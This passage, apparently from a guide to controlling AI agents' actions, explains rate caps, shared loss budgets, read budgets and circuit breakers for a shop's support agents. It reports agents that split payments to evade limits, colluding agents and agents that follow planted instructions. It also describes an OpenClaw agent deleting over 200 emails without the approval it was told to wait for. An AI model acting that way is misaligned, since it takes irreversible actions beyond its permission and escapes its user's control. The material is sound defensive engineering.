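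With GPT-5 nano, review improved results for both reads and writes. Among writes, the benefit was clear for cancelling orders and changing items, but uncertain for changing payments. With Claude Haiku 5.5, reviewing reads had almost no effect on average, though reviewing lookups of account details did help. The value of review therefore depends on the agent and the action, and a company may gain little by reviewing every call.

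The experiment measured completed tasks rather than prevented losses, so correcting a wrong item counted as much as stopping an expensive mistake would have. The agents were small, and Sawarni and colleagues acknowledge that stronger ones may benefit less. No person reviewed the calls afterwards, so the study can't show whether a model's opinion would make a manager more accurate or just more trusting.

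A reviewing model's decisions can also depend on how the question is worded. Pochampally gave ten models the same choices in five equivalent formats. Across the formats, the share of cases in which a model chose to act varied by 4.2 percentage points for the most consistent model and 52.5 for the least consistent. When three of the models had explicit written rules to follow, their accuracy, averaged equally across the types of case, was at least 97.3%. The criteria the shop writes for its managers would therefore help the model too.

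The model still shouldn't release money, but it could return a flawed refund request to the agent or add evidence for the manager. If it returned 20 of every 100 requests and the agents didn't resubmit them, the mean wait would fall from 1.8 to 0.4 minutes. The shop could test whether the model also improves the managers' decisions by having it review a random half of the held refunds, then comparing how many deliberately planted bad refunds the managers approve in each half.

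## Caps and budgets on what agents do in total

The shop's rules allow a $20 refund on a damaged order without review, and they stop an agent from sending 400 refunds from a single ticket. But suppose word spreads online that the shop pays anyone who reports a broken $20 candle, and 400 customers each open a ticket. The gateway allows every refund, because each ticket is a medium-risk task and each refund matches its order, and the shop loses $8,000. RATION's thresholds wouldn't prevent this either, because they apply to one task at a time.

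*Compositional Policy Violations* (2026) describes a smaller case, in which an agent makes three purchases of $90 in a day. Each is within the limit for a single purchase, but together they exceed the daily limit. Financial regulators have long had rules against structuring, which means splitting a payment to stay under a threshold. *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) tested payment splitting on agents. It succeeded every time when the policy had no limit on the total, and never when it had one. Requiring a person's approval made no difference, because the policy let small payments through without it.

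### The token bucket

A cap on the number of writes in a period is the simplest limit on a total, and a token bucket is a common way to enforce one. The bucket holds at most *b* tokens, which are only a count and are unrelated to access tokens. Each write removes one token, and the gateway adds *r* tokens a minute until the bucket is full. When the bucket is empty, the gateway refuses the write.

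In *t* minutes, an agent can use the tokens that were in the bucket at the start, which is *b* at most, and those the gateway has added since, which is *rt* at most. The number of writes that pass is therefore no more than

*b* + *rt*.

With *b* = 10 and *r* = 4 a minute, up to 10 + 4 × 60 = 250 refunds can pass in an hour. If the 400 candle refunds all arrived within ten minutes, 50 would get through and the shop would lose $1,000 instead of $8,000.

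The bucket's size allows for short bursts of ordinary work, and the refill rate limits losses over longer periods. Four a minute would still allow 5,770 refunds in a day, or $115,400 at $20 each. The shop could add a second bucket that refills much more slowly and require each refund to pass both. It could also count dollars instead of writes, so that a $60 refund uses three times as much as a $20 one.

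Some gateways count requests in fixed periods instead. If the counter resets every minute, an agent can use one full allowance just before the reset and another just after it. In *OpenPort Protocol*, a specification for gateways between agents and applications, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) call their rule a fixed window, but their formula counts requests over the preceding 60 seconds, which avoids this problem. Their software allows 240 requests in that time. The candle refunds would stay well below that limit even at 40 a minute. Such a cap protects a server from overload, but a cap on losses has to depend on how much the writes could cost.

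OpenPort turns most writes into drafts for a person to review. A request over the limit must not create a draft, because an agent stuck in a loop could otherwise fill the review queue. The gateway should also return a wait time, since an agent that retries immediately adds to the load.

*AgentWall* (Aravind, 2026) tested a similar cap in a program that checks agents' actions on a developer's own computer. The limit was 30 shell commands in 60 seconds. When a script sent 35, AgentWall allowed the first 30 and refused the last five. This confirms that the counter works when calls arrive one after another, but the test didn't cover calls that arrive at the same time.

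### What to count by

To set a cap, the shop also has to decide whether to count writes by credential, task, agent, tenant or tool. A tenant is an organisation whose data a shared system keeps separate from other organisations' data, so here the tenant is the whole shop.

| Count by | What the limit covers | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Credential | Every write that uses one key | The agent finds a second key |
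| Task | A loop within one ticket | The candle claims arrive on 400 tickets |
| Agent | One agent's work across all its tickets | Fifty agents send eight refunds each |
| Tenant | Every agent that works for the shop | One busy agent uses the whole allowance and blocks the others |
| Tool | One kind of write, such as refunds | The agent issues store credit instead |

A gateway can keep several of these counts and allow a write only if it stays within the limit for each one. For the candle claims, the most useful count is the number of refunds across the whole shop, which is a count by both tool and tenant.

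OpenPort requires a limit on requests for each pair of credential and network address. It also recommends limits by application, tenant, tool and type of request. Under the required limit alone, a thief who used one stolen credential from ten addresses would get ten allowances, or 2,400 requests a minute. An operator should therefore also limit each credential's total requests across all addresses.

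*Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026), a design for agents that manage servers, gives each agent and each session separate budgets for tool calls, model use, money and changes to data. It argues that runaway loops are the most likely harm because they don't need an attacker. This is a judgement, not a measured result, but it is a good reason to cap even agents that never read anything from outsiders.

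### Two refunds and room for one

Suppose the shop allows $2,000 of ordinary refunds a day and has paid out $1,940. Two agents each request a $60 refund at the same moment. The gateway checks the day's total once for each request, finds $60 left both times, and sends both payments. The total is now $2,060, although each check was correct when the gateway made it.

Peng and Wu (2026), in *Stateful Governance for Concurrent Agentic Systems*, reproduced this error on PostgreSQL. They sent 256 transfers against a budget with room for 50. About 80 went through when the program looked up the total, decided and then made the transfer. Leaving the decision to Cedar didn't help, because the total could still change between the decision and the transfer. Exactly 50 went through when the program either locked the budget until the transfer was complete or reserved the money first.

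To reserve money, the gateway checks the total and raises it in one indivisible step. The first $60 request brings the shop's total to $2,000, leaving nothing in the budget for the second. Once the payment provider confirms the refund, the gateway counts the reserved money as spent. If the refund fails, it releases the reservation.

If the provider doesn't answer, the gateway should keep the money reserved, as ToolFence does with an unconfirmed use of a permission. *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation* (2026) points out that no timeout is long enough to make releasing the money safe, because a payment that never happened looks the same as one whose confirmation is late. *Bounded Autonomy* (2026), which applies the same method to agents' use of language models, also saves a record before sending each call. After a crash, such records should show which reservations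 are still open.

A reservation also ensures that a refund the manager approves still fits the budget. Without a reservation, other refunds could use up the day's budget while the $900 refund waits for review, and the final check would refuse it even if the manager had approved it. Peng and Wu tested this with other requests competing for the same budget. A system that only rechecked the budget at the end lost every pending approval, while one that made reservations kept them all. However, nobody else can use the $900 while the manager decides.

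Alternatively, the shop could divide the budget in advance. *Global Coherence* (2026) proves that agents can't enforce a shared limit if each checks only its own spending. It proposes either a single ledger that covers all agents or a fixed share for each. Fixed shares need no coordination, but they can leave money unused. With 50 agents, each share of the $2,000 would be $40, so no agent could refund the $60 lamp even if the others had spent nothing.

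In *Token Budgets* (2026), three agents running at once on a shared spending limit for model use exceeded it in all 30 trials without protection. With any one of four safeguards, they exceeded it in none of 30. The budget arithmetic also needs testing. *Concordat* (2026), a toolkit in which an agent passes part of its budget to any agent it delegates to, once accepted negative amounts, so an agent could have handed over minus $100 and ended up with $100 more to spend.

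### The irreversibility budget

A budget in dollars works for refunds but not for a mixture of refunds, cancelled orders and deleted files. It also counts the full price of a purchase as lost, even when the company can return the purchase for a small fee. *The Irreversibility Budget* (Mohammadi and Bindschaedler, September 2026) proposes counting each write's residual loss against the budget, meaning what the company would still lose after trying to undo the write.

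Nobody knows this loss in advance, so the charge is a cautious estimate. If *L* is the residual loss from a write, the charge *c* is the amount for which

P(*L* ≤ *c*) = 0.95.

The loss should exceed the charge only one time in 20. In the paper's simulation, the company recovers three-quarters of a purchase's value on average, but the 95th-percentile loss is 52% of that value. The charge for a $10,000 purchase is therefore $5,200, although the average loss is $2,500.

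A trusted registry identifies the type of write from the tool, the address of the request and the payment receipt, and a pricing service sets the charge for that type without input from the agent. If the registry can't identify the type, the service applies the highest charge of any type that fits.

Three ledgers record the charges: one for the agent, one for the workflow it belongs to and one for the tenant. Each ledger has a budget *B* for a set period, and each write goes through these steps:

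1. The pricing service sets the charge *c*.
2. The system checks that *reserved* + *committed* + *c* ≤ *B* in all three ledgers, and refuses the write if any of them lacks room.
3. In the same indivisible step, it adds *c* to the reserved amount in each ledger.
4. If the write goes through, the system confirms the reservation by moving *c* to the committed amount. If the write doesn't happen, it cancels the reservation and the budget becomes available again.

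Suppose an agent in the shop has used $300 of its $500 limit, and all refunds together have used $1,960 of their $2,000 limit. A $60 refund, charged in full, fits in the agent's ledger but not in the refund ledger, so the system refuses it.

### Fifty buyers and one price alert

Mohammadi and Bindschaedler tested the design on a simulated company with 50 purchasing agents. Each agent could place orders of up to $50,000 and had a limit on how often it could order. The company could tolerate a total loss of $250,000. Then a supplier's price alert gave all the agents a reason to buy at the same time. At the simulated rates, the agents proposed about 125 purchases during the alert and about 24 in the rest of the run, which lasted 19 times as long as the alert.

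The table shows the average loss as a multiple of the $250,000 that the company could tolerate.

| Number of agents | Separate caps only | Shared budget |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | Within the tolerance | About 0.48 |
| 50 | 2.4 | About 0.48 |
| 200 | 9.7 | About 0.48 |
| 1,000 | 48 | About 0.48 |

With separate caps, 50 agents exceeded the tolerance in all 300 runs, and 1,000 agents lost about $12 million on average. With the budget, no run exceeded the tolerance. The failure of separate caps is almost a matter of arithmetic, because 50 agents can commit $2.5 million with one purchase each and nothing checks the total. The figure of 0.48 also follows from the prices. Charges are about twice the average loss, so a full ledger corresponds to a loss of about half the budget.

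The comparison was with a circuit breaker that stopped all the agents once their observed losses reached $250,000. When the breaker received loss data instantly, the final loss was 1.03 times the tolerance. When the data arrived 50 time steps late, the final loss was 2.2 times the tolerance, hardly better than with no breaker. The burst of buying also lasted 50 steps, so it was over before the data could trigger the breaker. A breaker that detects abnormal activity, instead of waiting for losses, can act before losses appear.

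The budget also limited how much attackers could transfer by deliberate splitting. When they divided a $1.5 million transfer into pieces below the cap, all of it got past the separate caps. The budget let through $459,000, however small the pieces, because each dollar transferred used 52 cents of the $250,000 budget, which was enough for about $481,000 of transfers. Limiting each agent to 5% of the budget reduced the amount to $200,000. In the same test, 40 colluding agents also could not exceed the overall budget.

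The simulation assumes that agents react to the same event in the same way. To check this, Mohammadi and Bindschaedler analysed 38,452 recorded runs from two public benchmarks, including AgentDojo. Among AgentDojo runs that met the same planted instruction, an average of 84% produced the same external effect, even though the agents had different tasks. The runs come from tests rather than use in companies, but they suggest that agents sharing a source of information will often make the same mistake.

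### Work that the budget refuses

A budget equal to the tolerance let through all the routine purchases made before the alert, but only 14% of those made during it. Some of the refused purchases may have been good, since the agents were responding sensibly to the price. Half that budget still let through 93% of routine purchases.

The greater harm comes after the burst, when the agents have spent the budget and can't make even ordinary purchases until the next period begins. An attacker who can't steal money could still stop a company's work by exhausting its budget. Separate ledgers reduce the damage. In one test, a rogue workflow used up so much of the shared budget that another workflow completed only 48% of its work. When each workflow was limited to 60% of the budget, the other workflow completed 89%.

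A larger budget blocks less work but protects less. Because the charges are above the average loss, the budget could be somewhat larger than the tolerance without adding much risk. But when the budget was twice the tolerance, up to a third of runs exceeded the tolerance.

People can also approve extra purchases. In the simulation, an authority that could approve 50 exceptions per period restored completed work after the burst to 93% and added $75,000 of exposure. Each exception came out of a separate, recorded allowance, leaving the original budget unchanged. Similarly, the shop's recall ticket has its own $8,000 and doesn't use the daily $2,000 for ordinary refunds. Without a limit on exceptions, tired reviewers could approve the whole burst.

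### When the prices are wrong

The ledger guarantees only that the total of the charges stays within the budget. *CASEL* (2026), which describes a similar ledger for a single agent, proves what more it takes to limit the harm itself. Let *hₜ* be the harm from step *t* and *cₜ* its charge. If the expected harm of every step that runs is at most its charge, given what the system knows at that point, and the charges add up to at most *B*, then

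E[Σ *hₜ*] ≤ *B*.

This limits the average harm over many runs but not the harm in the worst run. The condition is also hard to meet, because an estimate that is right on average will be too low for some steps.

Mohammadi and Bindschaedler broke the condition in several ways.

| What went wrong | Runs that exceeded the tolerance |
|---|---|
| Every charge was half its correct level | 32% |
| Colluding agents' final transfers had the label "refundable" | 77% |
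| The alert also cut average recovery from 75% to 25% | 59% |
| The same, but charges rose after five time steps | 39% |

In the third case, a $10,000 purchase loses $7,500 on average, but the charge is still $5,200. The estimate was sound for one purchase on an ordinary day, but it failed when all the agents bought the same thing and had trouble returning it at the same time. Raising the charges during the burst helped only if the system reacted quickly. With a delay of ten steps, the result was no better than leaving the charges unchanged.

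Charging too much is safer than charging too little. At four times the correct charge, only 5% of the proposed purchases by value went through, but staff would notice the refusals and could correct the charge. Charges that are too low cause no refusals, so nobody notices the error until the losses arrive. As a further precaution, when an action costs less than its charge, the system in *Insuring Every Action* (2026) does not immediately return the difference to the budget and uses it only as data for setting later charges.

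For a mix of refundable and non-refundable purchases, a budget with accurate prices let through 1.8 times as much value as a cap that treated every dollar as lost. The ratio fell to 1.2 when the types of purchase were more alike, so a shop whose agent only sends refunds would gain little over a plain dollar limit.

These results come from a simulation in which the authors chose the losses and, except in the tests above, knew the correct prices. They didn't test refunds to the budget or the full cycle of reserving, confirming and cancelling. A company would have to estimate its own charges and compare them with what it recovers. One reservation and confirmation took a median of 2.6 millionths of a second in memory on a single machine, but a ledger that has to survive a crash would be slower.

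### Data that agents read

Reads can add up as well. An agent that may view 100 orders at a time can copy all 48,000 in 480 permitted requests. *FactGate* limits this total disclosure with a budget. It breaks data into small facts, such as the value of one field in one row, and counts each fact against the budget only the first time a task uses it.

There are three budgets. The first covers the values that appear in answers. The second covers the facts behind those answers, because an average over 48,000 orders is one number that depends on every order. The third covers the questions, since the agent learns something even from the answer "no orders match". Suppose a query asks for two fields from every row in one department, and three rows match. The answer contains six values. It depends on 12 facts: those six values, the department field in each row, and the existence of each row. Repeating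 the query uses no more of any budget, and splitting it in two uses no more of the first two.

FactGate releases an answer only if it fits the budget. It runs the query, holds the result while it updates the ledger, and then releases the result. If an agent delegates part of its task, both agents draw on the same ledger, so delegating doesn't increase the total budget.

In one test, an agent's script made 100 queries, some of them based on earlier answers. PostgreSQL's row-level security, which controls which rows a login can read, answered all 100. FactGate, with budgets set at about 70% of the facts the whole script would use, answered 36 queries, refused the 37th and released nothing more. In a pilot with the same script, limits on the number of rows or queries, also set at 70%, let the agent use all 18 underlying facts, while FactGate stopped at 12 regardless of the order of the queries.

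The budget doesn't limit what an agent can infer. An agent can find a hidden 64-bit number in 64 questions, within the default budget of 128, by asking whether the number is above or below a chosen value and halving the range each time. A refusal also reveals a little, because the agent learns that the answer would have needed more new facts than the budget had left. A second approved task starts with a fresh budget, so someone has to notice if a user keeps requesting new tasks for the same data.

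FactGate is also slow. A new query took between 21.8 and 144 times as long as the same query sent directly to PostgreSQL. It accepted only 22 of 40 test queries that a language model had written without adapting them to FactGate's limits. It also works on fixed copies of data made for reporting rather than on a live database, so it might suit an agent that writes weekly sales reports, but the shop's support agent needs current orders.

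For that agent, the shop could apply the central idea by counting how many different customers' records it opens in a day. If it normally opens about 60, a cap of 100 would leave room for a busy day. Opening the same record again wouldn't count toward the cap, and spreading the lookups over many tickets wouldn't avoid it.

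## Circuit breakers that stop abnormal bursts

A cap has to leave room for the busiest ordinary day, so an agent that goes wrong on a quiet day can do a lot of damage before it reaches the cap. If the cap for ordinary refunds is $2,000 a day, an agent could send 100 mistaken refunds of $20 in a few minutes without exceeding it. A circuit breaker can stop the agent sooner by reacting to a change in activity, such as a jump from a few refunds an hour to ten a minute.

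### A software pattern with its purpose reversed

Programmers first used circuit breakers to cope with unreliable services. *Circuit Breaker* (2014), an article on Martin Fowler's website, credits Michael Nygard's book *Release It* with popularising the pattern. Suppose a shop's website requests prices from a delivery company's server that has stopped responding. Each request waits until it times out, and enough waiting requests can bring down the website too. A breaker counts the failures and, after a set number, returns an error immediately without contacting the server.

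The breaker can be closed, open or half-open. While it is closed, requests go through. According to Microsoft's *Circuit Breaker Pattern*, it opens and starts a timer when there are too many failures within a given period. When the timer runs out, the breaker becomes half-open and lets a trial request through. It closes again if the trial succeeds and restarts the timer if the trial fails.

The original circuit breaker design protects a caller from a failing service, but a breaker between an agent and a database has to protect the data from the caller. In the sample code in *Circuit Breaker*, five failures open the breaker and any success resets the count to zero. That breaker wouldn't stop an agent from issuing 400 mistaken refunds, because every refund would succeed. An agent's breaker has to count successful writes as well as failures. It also needs a different half-open state, because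 a trial write can do harm and its success doesn't show that the agent has recovered.

| State | Breaker for a failing service | Breaker for an agent's writes |
|---|---|---|
| Closed | Requests go through while the breaker counts failures | Writes go through the gateway's usual checks while the breaker counts them |
| Open | Every request gets an immediate error | The gateway refuses every write from the agent |
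| Half-open | A trial request goes through when a timer runs out | Once a person has investigated, a few writes go through, each after review |

The "circuit breaker" in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (2024) is an unrelated training method that changes a language model's internal representations to prevent harmful output.

### What to count, and what is normal

Writes per minute is the simplest quantity to count, but one write can change 48,000 rows, so the breaker should also count the rows changed, the money moved and the number of customers affected. Refused writes are worth counting too, because an agent that keeps requesting forbidden writes has probably gone wrong.

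*ClawSentry* (2026), a security monitor for agents, by default raises an agent's risk score when the agent makes 10 calls to one tool in five seconds, 20 calls to one tool in a minute, or 60 calls of any kind in a minute. The shop's 400 refunds in ten minutes would exceed the second limit but not the first, because only about three arrive every five seconds. ClawSentry counts each session separately, so it would not react if 50 agents each sent eight refunds over those ten minutes.

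To recognise abnormal activity, the breaker also needs a baseline, which is a record of normal activity to compare with.

| Baseline | What it is good at detecting | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| One agent's history | A change in that agent | Mistakes the agent has always made, and anything a new agent does |
| All tasks of one type | A damaged-lamp ticket with far more writes than similar tickets | Mistakes on a task the gateway has put in the wrong category |
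| The whole fleet of agents | Many agents doing slightly more than usual | One agent doing far more than usual |

Suppose a company has 200 agents that each make four writes a minute on average, independently of one another. The fleet makes about 800 writes a minute, with a standard deviation of about 28. If one agent starts making 40 writes a minute, the fleet's total rises by 36, which is hard to tell from ordinary variation. If every agent starts making five, the total rises by 200, or about seven standard deviations, although five writes in a minute is normal for any single agent. The company therefore needs a baseline for each agent and another for the whole fleet.

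### Three ways to detect a burst

Let *xₜ* be the number of writes an agent makes in minute *t*. The simplest test is a fixed threshold *L*, which trips the breaker if

*xₜ* ≥ *L*.

A moving average compares the current minute with the previous *w* minutes. The breaker trips if the current count is more than *c* times the recent average:

*xₜ* > *c* × (*xₜ*₋₁ + … + *xₜ*₋*w*) / *w*.

This adapts to ordinary changes, such as a busy evening, without anyone having to adjust the threshold.

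A cumulative sum, or CUSUM, adds up small excesses over time. The statistician E. S. Page introduced it in 1954. If μ is the normal average and *k* is an allowance for harmless variation, the sum is

*Sₜ* = max(0, *Sₜ*₋₁ + *xₜ* − μ − *k*),

and the breaker trips when *Sₜ* reaches a threshold *h*. With μ = 4, *k* = 2 and *h* = 18, each minute adds the number of writes above six, and a minute with fewer than six reduces the sum. Five minutes with 9, 10, 9, 11 and 9 writes add 3, 4, 3, 5 and 3. The sum reaches 18 and the breaker trips, although a fixed threshold of 17 writes a minute would have allowed every one of those minutes.

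The table compares the tests on two changes in an agent that normally makes four writes a minute. The middle column allows for random variation in the counts around their average, and the last column does not.

| Test | The average doubles to eight a minute | The rate rises by 10% every minute |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed threshold of 17 | Trips after about four and a half hours on average | Trips in the 16th minute |
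| Three times the average of the last ten minutes | Probably never trips | Never trips |
| CUSUM with the settings above | Trips after about nine minutes on average | Trips in the 11th minute |

The moving average fails because the burst becomes part of the baseline. At 10% growth a minute, the agent would be making more than 1,200 writes a minute after an hour, but never more than 1.63 times its recent average. *Autonomous Topology Mutation* (2026) reports the same problem in a system that splits an overloaded agent into two. The system originally set its threshold at the 95th percentile of all loads observed so far, so under sustained overload the threshold rose with the load and the split never happened. The fix was to calculate the threshold from the first 20 measurements and then freeze it.

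A frozen baseline can go out of date because, as *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) notes, the requests, the model and its tools can all change. The company should therefore rebuild the baseline after an update, using only activity that someone has checked.

CUSUM also helps with the clean-up by giving staff a rough point from which to start looking for bad writes. The last time the sum was zero is a standard estimate of when the change began, according to *Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes* (2026), which uses CUSUM to detect malicious prompts.

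When an agent is fast, how often a breaker checks matters as much as which test it uses. A breaker that runs once a minute could let 40 refunds through before its first check. At the speed of the alleged Claude Code deletion, about 466 files a second, it would let through nearly 28,000 deletions. If the breaker updates its count before each write, a fixed threshold of 17 stops the 17th write.

### How often a breaker trips by mistake

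A low threshold catches bursts sooner but causes more false trips. If the breaker checks all 200 agents once a minute for eight hours, it makes 200 × 480 = 96,000 checks a day. Suppose normal writes follow a Poisson distribution, the standard model for events that happen independently at a steady average rate. With an average of four a minute, the probability of exactly *n* writes in a minute is

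P(*X* = *n*) = *e*⁻⁴ × 4ⁿ / *n*!

The probability of 12 or more writes in a minute is about 0.000915, or roughly one minute in 1,100. At 96,000 checks a day, that produces about 88 false trips.

| Threshold | Chance of a false trip at each check | False trips across 200 agents |
|---|---|---|
| 12 writes | 0.0915% | About 88 a day |
| 17 writes | 0.00011% | About one in nine days |

With the settings above, CUSUM would cause no more false trips than the threshold of 17. The moving average would cause well over 200 a day, because an average over only ten minutes is itself unreliable. Another option is to trip only after three consecutive minutes with nine or more writes. This would cause about one false trip a day, but an agent sending 40 refunds a minute could complete about 120 before the breaker tripped.

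Real activity is burstier than a Poisson distribution predicts. An agent may wait for a language model or a person, then make many writes in quick succession. *From LLM Inference to Agentic Workloads* (2026) examined a day of activity from three deployed agent applications and found that sessions spent far more time idle than working. In *A Year in LLM Serving* (2026), requests to most language models arrived in uneven clusters, and one busy period tended to follow another. *Human-Less LLM Serving* (2026) cites records in which the typical gap between an agent's requests was close to zero, compared with two to five seconds for people. All three papers cover language model activity rather than database writes, but an agent's writes probably follow a similar pattern.

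Even mild burstiness can greatly increase the number of false trips. Suppose each agent is idle half the time and averages eight writes per active minute, so its overall average is still four. With the threshold at 17, the company would get about 178 false trips a day instead of one in nine days. It would have to raise the threshold to about 25 to make them rare again. The company should therefore set the threshold from its own logs, using the highest counts as well as the average.

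Even a low false trip rate can mean that most trips are false, because real attacks and runaway agents are rare. In 2000, Axelsson, in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, worked this out for systems that detect break-ins on computer networks. If *I* is an intrusion and *A* an alarm, the chance that an alarm is genuine is

P(*I*|*A*) = P(*I*) P(*A*|*I*) / [P(*I*) P(*A*|*I*) + P(¬*I*) P(*A*|¬*I*)].

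He assumed a million log records a day, including two intrusions of ten records each. If a detector caught every intrusion and raised false alarms on only one harmless record in 100,000, about a third of its alarms would be false. With one false alarm per 1,000 harmless records, only about 2% of alarms would be genuine. He drew on research in power stations and factories to argue that operators stop trusting an alarm long before that point.

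Suppose one of the 200 agents runs out of control each month and the breaker always catches it. Under the Poisson assumption, a threshold of 12 would produce about 2,600 false trips for that one genuine trip. A threshold of 17 would produce about three false trips, so about one trip in four would be genuine, and staff could reasonably investigate every trip. A false trip also does more harm than a false alarm because it stops the agent's work even if nobody responds.

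More sophisticated monitors can also raise false alarms. Zheng and colleagues cite formal monitors that caught most attacks in recorded agent runs but also flagged 29.3% of the harmless runs.

### The Drift theft and other misuse that looks normal

In August 2025 thieves copied data from many companies' accounts at Salesforce, which stores customer records. They used tokens stolen from Drift, an AI chat agent owned by the software company Salesloft. In *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift*, Larsen, Lin and colleagues at Google (2025) date the thefts to between 8 and 18 August and say that no flaw in Salesforce's core platform was involved. Google told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations.

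Cloudflare (2025), an internet services company and one of the victims, published a timeline. The thief first logged in on 12 August and spent several hours on 14 August counting records, studying Cloudflare's support system and looking up the limits on API use. At 11:11:56 on 17 August, the thief started a single bulk job that copied the text of Cloudflare's support cases in just over three minutes. The thief then deleted the job to hide it.

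Salesloft and Salesforce cancelled the tokens on 20 August. In an announcement that day, Salesloft asked customers to reconnect the two systems but didn't mention stolen tokens (Krebs on Security, 2025). Cloudflare learned of the theft on 23 August, six days after the bulk job.

This burst under valid access is well documented, though a human attacker caused it and copied the data rather than changing it. A breaker that counted requests probably would not have tripped, because the final theft took only a few requests. A breaker that counted exported records could have stopped the job partway. The thief had also switched to a new network address that morning, and there was no obvious reason for a chat tool to export the text of every support case. Cloudflare now recommends monitoring for large exports and for logins from unfamiliar locations.

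A single destructive call, like the one at PocketOS, doesn't trip a breaker that counts writes, so the damage estimate has to catch it.

Slow misuse is hard to detect for the opposite reason. Suppose an agent that normally makes four writes a minute starts adding one fraudulent $20 refund every minute. Its average rises to five, still below the six at which the CUSUM begins to grow, so the breaker probably wouldn't trip. The fraud would cost $9,600 over eight hours if the shop's daily budget didn't stop it at $2,000 or less. An attacker can also increase misuse gradually. Axelsson warned that a detector that learns from activity can learn to accept misuse introduced this way.

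A legitimate new task can look like an attack. When the shop recalls its faulty lamps, 400 refunds in ten minutes are correct, but they would trip a breaker whose baseline comes from ordinary support work. The manager who approves the recall should therefore enter the expected number of refunds on its ticket, and the breaker should use that number only for that recall. The agent must not be able to change the number, because a planted instruction could then make it enter one for a recall that never happened.

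### The deleted inbox

In a second case, an AI agent caused the burst. In February 2026 Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, connected an OpenClaw agent to her main email inbox. She told it to suggest deletions and wait for her approval. According to TechBriefly (2026), it deleted more than 200 emails without waiting. Ahmed (2026), in *The world’s largest tech gathering is talking about ‘accountability laundering’*, quotes Yue's post: "I couldn't stop it from my phone." She had to run to the computer that hosted the agent.

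The OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026), whose summary is AI-generated, refers to hundreds of deleted emails, while the AI Incident Database's *Summer Yue* page says only that the agent reportedly tried to delete them. Both rely on Yue's account. She had first-hand knowledge and little reason to invent an embarrassing mistake, so the deletion seems well supported.

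The cause is less certain. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* reports Yue's explanation that the large inbox triggered context compaction, in which the agent's program compresses earlier text to make room for more. Compaction may have removed her instruction to wait.

The agent had worked well for weeks on a small test inbox. If it made no unapproved deletions there, a breaker in front of the mail server could have tripped after the first few in the real inbox. Yue could also have tripped the breaker by hand from her phone, without relying on the agent to follow an instruction.

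*Token Budgets* lists 63 confirmed cases between 2023 and 2026 in which agents overspent, for instance by retrying a failed step in a loop. It includes only cases where something went wrong, so it doesn't show how often agents overspend. The damage was usually the cost of running the agent, but a similar loop could send repeated refunds.

### What a trip has to stop

The circuit breaker has to block writes at the gateway, because the program around the model may already have sent tool calls by the time the model is stopped. *The Law of Stop* (2026) describes how stopping the model leaves pending actions running and completed changes in place. The gateway therefore also has to handle whatever the agent has already started.

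| What the agent has left | What should happen | What may remain |
|---|---|---|
| An open database transaction | The database rolls it back and releases its locks | A commit that finished just before the trip |
| A write waiting for approval | The gateway cancels it, even if a reviewer has approved it | A payment the provider has already accepted |
| A token | The issuer revokes it and the gateway stops using it | Copies or derived tokens that another system still accepts |
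| Work in a queue or with another agent | Each system that could carry it out refuses it | Work in a system that can't confirm it has stopped |
| A half-finished task | The gateway lists the completed and unfinished steps for staff | An order marked as refunded when no money has gone out |

In *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, Zhu and Wang (2026) describe how a write can still go through after an agent is shut down. An agent puts a job in a queue and makes a reservation with another service. An operator then cancels the task, revokes the agent's token and sees its process end. A remote worker can still take the job from the queue and complete the reservation.

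Their remedy is a fence at every service that can complete a write. Once fenced, a service refuses any write that depends on the cancelled authority. The services must also account for messages still travelling between them, because two services can each report an empty queue while a job is moving between them. If a service can't provide enough evidence, the result is "indeterminate", and no timeout changes it to "stopped".

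In Zhu and Wang's small test suite, delayed writes still went through in both runs that only cancelled the task, and in one run that withdrew the authority without setting a fence. The runs that withdrew the authority and set a fence blocked the writes, including one in which the system restarted. The tests used no outside providers, so they show that the method works as designed but not how well real payment companies or databases would support it.

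Revoking a token can also take time. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) explains that some agents can pass a narrower version of their token to another agent without contacting the issuer, so the issuer can't immediately cancel the narrower tokens. The OpenID Foundation, which develops login standards, has a protocol for sending such cancellations between systems in near real time, the Shared Signals Framework. A token that works for only a fixed number of operations limits the damage if the cancellation arrives late.

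*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) warns that sub-agents can keep running after the agent that started them has stopped, and recommends passing the interruption down to them. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026) proposes recording how long this takes, which actions finished first, and which agents the system couldn't reach. If the interruption takes longer than a preset limit, staff treat the delay as an incident.

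It is harder to decide whether to stop sibling agents, which work alongside the stopped agent but didn't receive their work from it. Stopping all of them would let one faulty agent close the whole support desk, but agents that read the same planted instruction often make the same mistake. *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) suggests a graduated response, from slowing particular agents to pausing all non-essential activity. The shop could stop one agent when its own count is abnormal, pause every agent that has read the same suspicious message, and stop all refunds only when the fleet's total is abnormal.

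Zhu and Wang add that a shared worker may be doing legitimate jobs for other agents. It should drop the stopped agent's jobs but continue with any that have separate, valid authority.

### Who may reset the breaker

A breaker for a failing service can reset itself, but an agent stuck in a loop would resume the loop after the reset. Suppose the breaker stops the 17th refund and resets after ten minutes. An agent that sends 40 refunds a minute could then get 16 through in each cycle, or more than 700 in eight hours.

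Resetting a breaker should follow the same rules as approving a held write, so in the shop the support manager decides and the agent can't. *Circuit Breaker* recommends that operations staff be able to trip or reset a breaker and that the system log every state change. Anyone on duty should be able to trip a breaker, since a mistaken trip usually causes only a delay.

Before resetting the breaker, the manager needs to know why it tripped, which writes went through and whether any work remains in other systems. *Distributional AGI Safety* also proposes that full operation resume only after someone has classified the anomaly and, if necessary, contained it. The manager could then set the breaker to half-open, so that the gateway holds the agent's next ten writes for review. If all ten are correct, the breaker closes. The company should leave the burst out of the baseline, or the next burst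 will look more normal.

If false trips are frequent, the manager may start resetting the breaker without checking why it tripped. The shop should record the cause of each trip and adjust the threshold when harmless work keeps tripping the breaker.

### Evidence from tests

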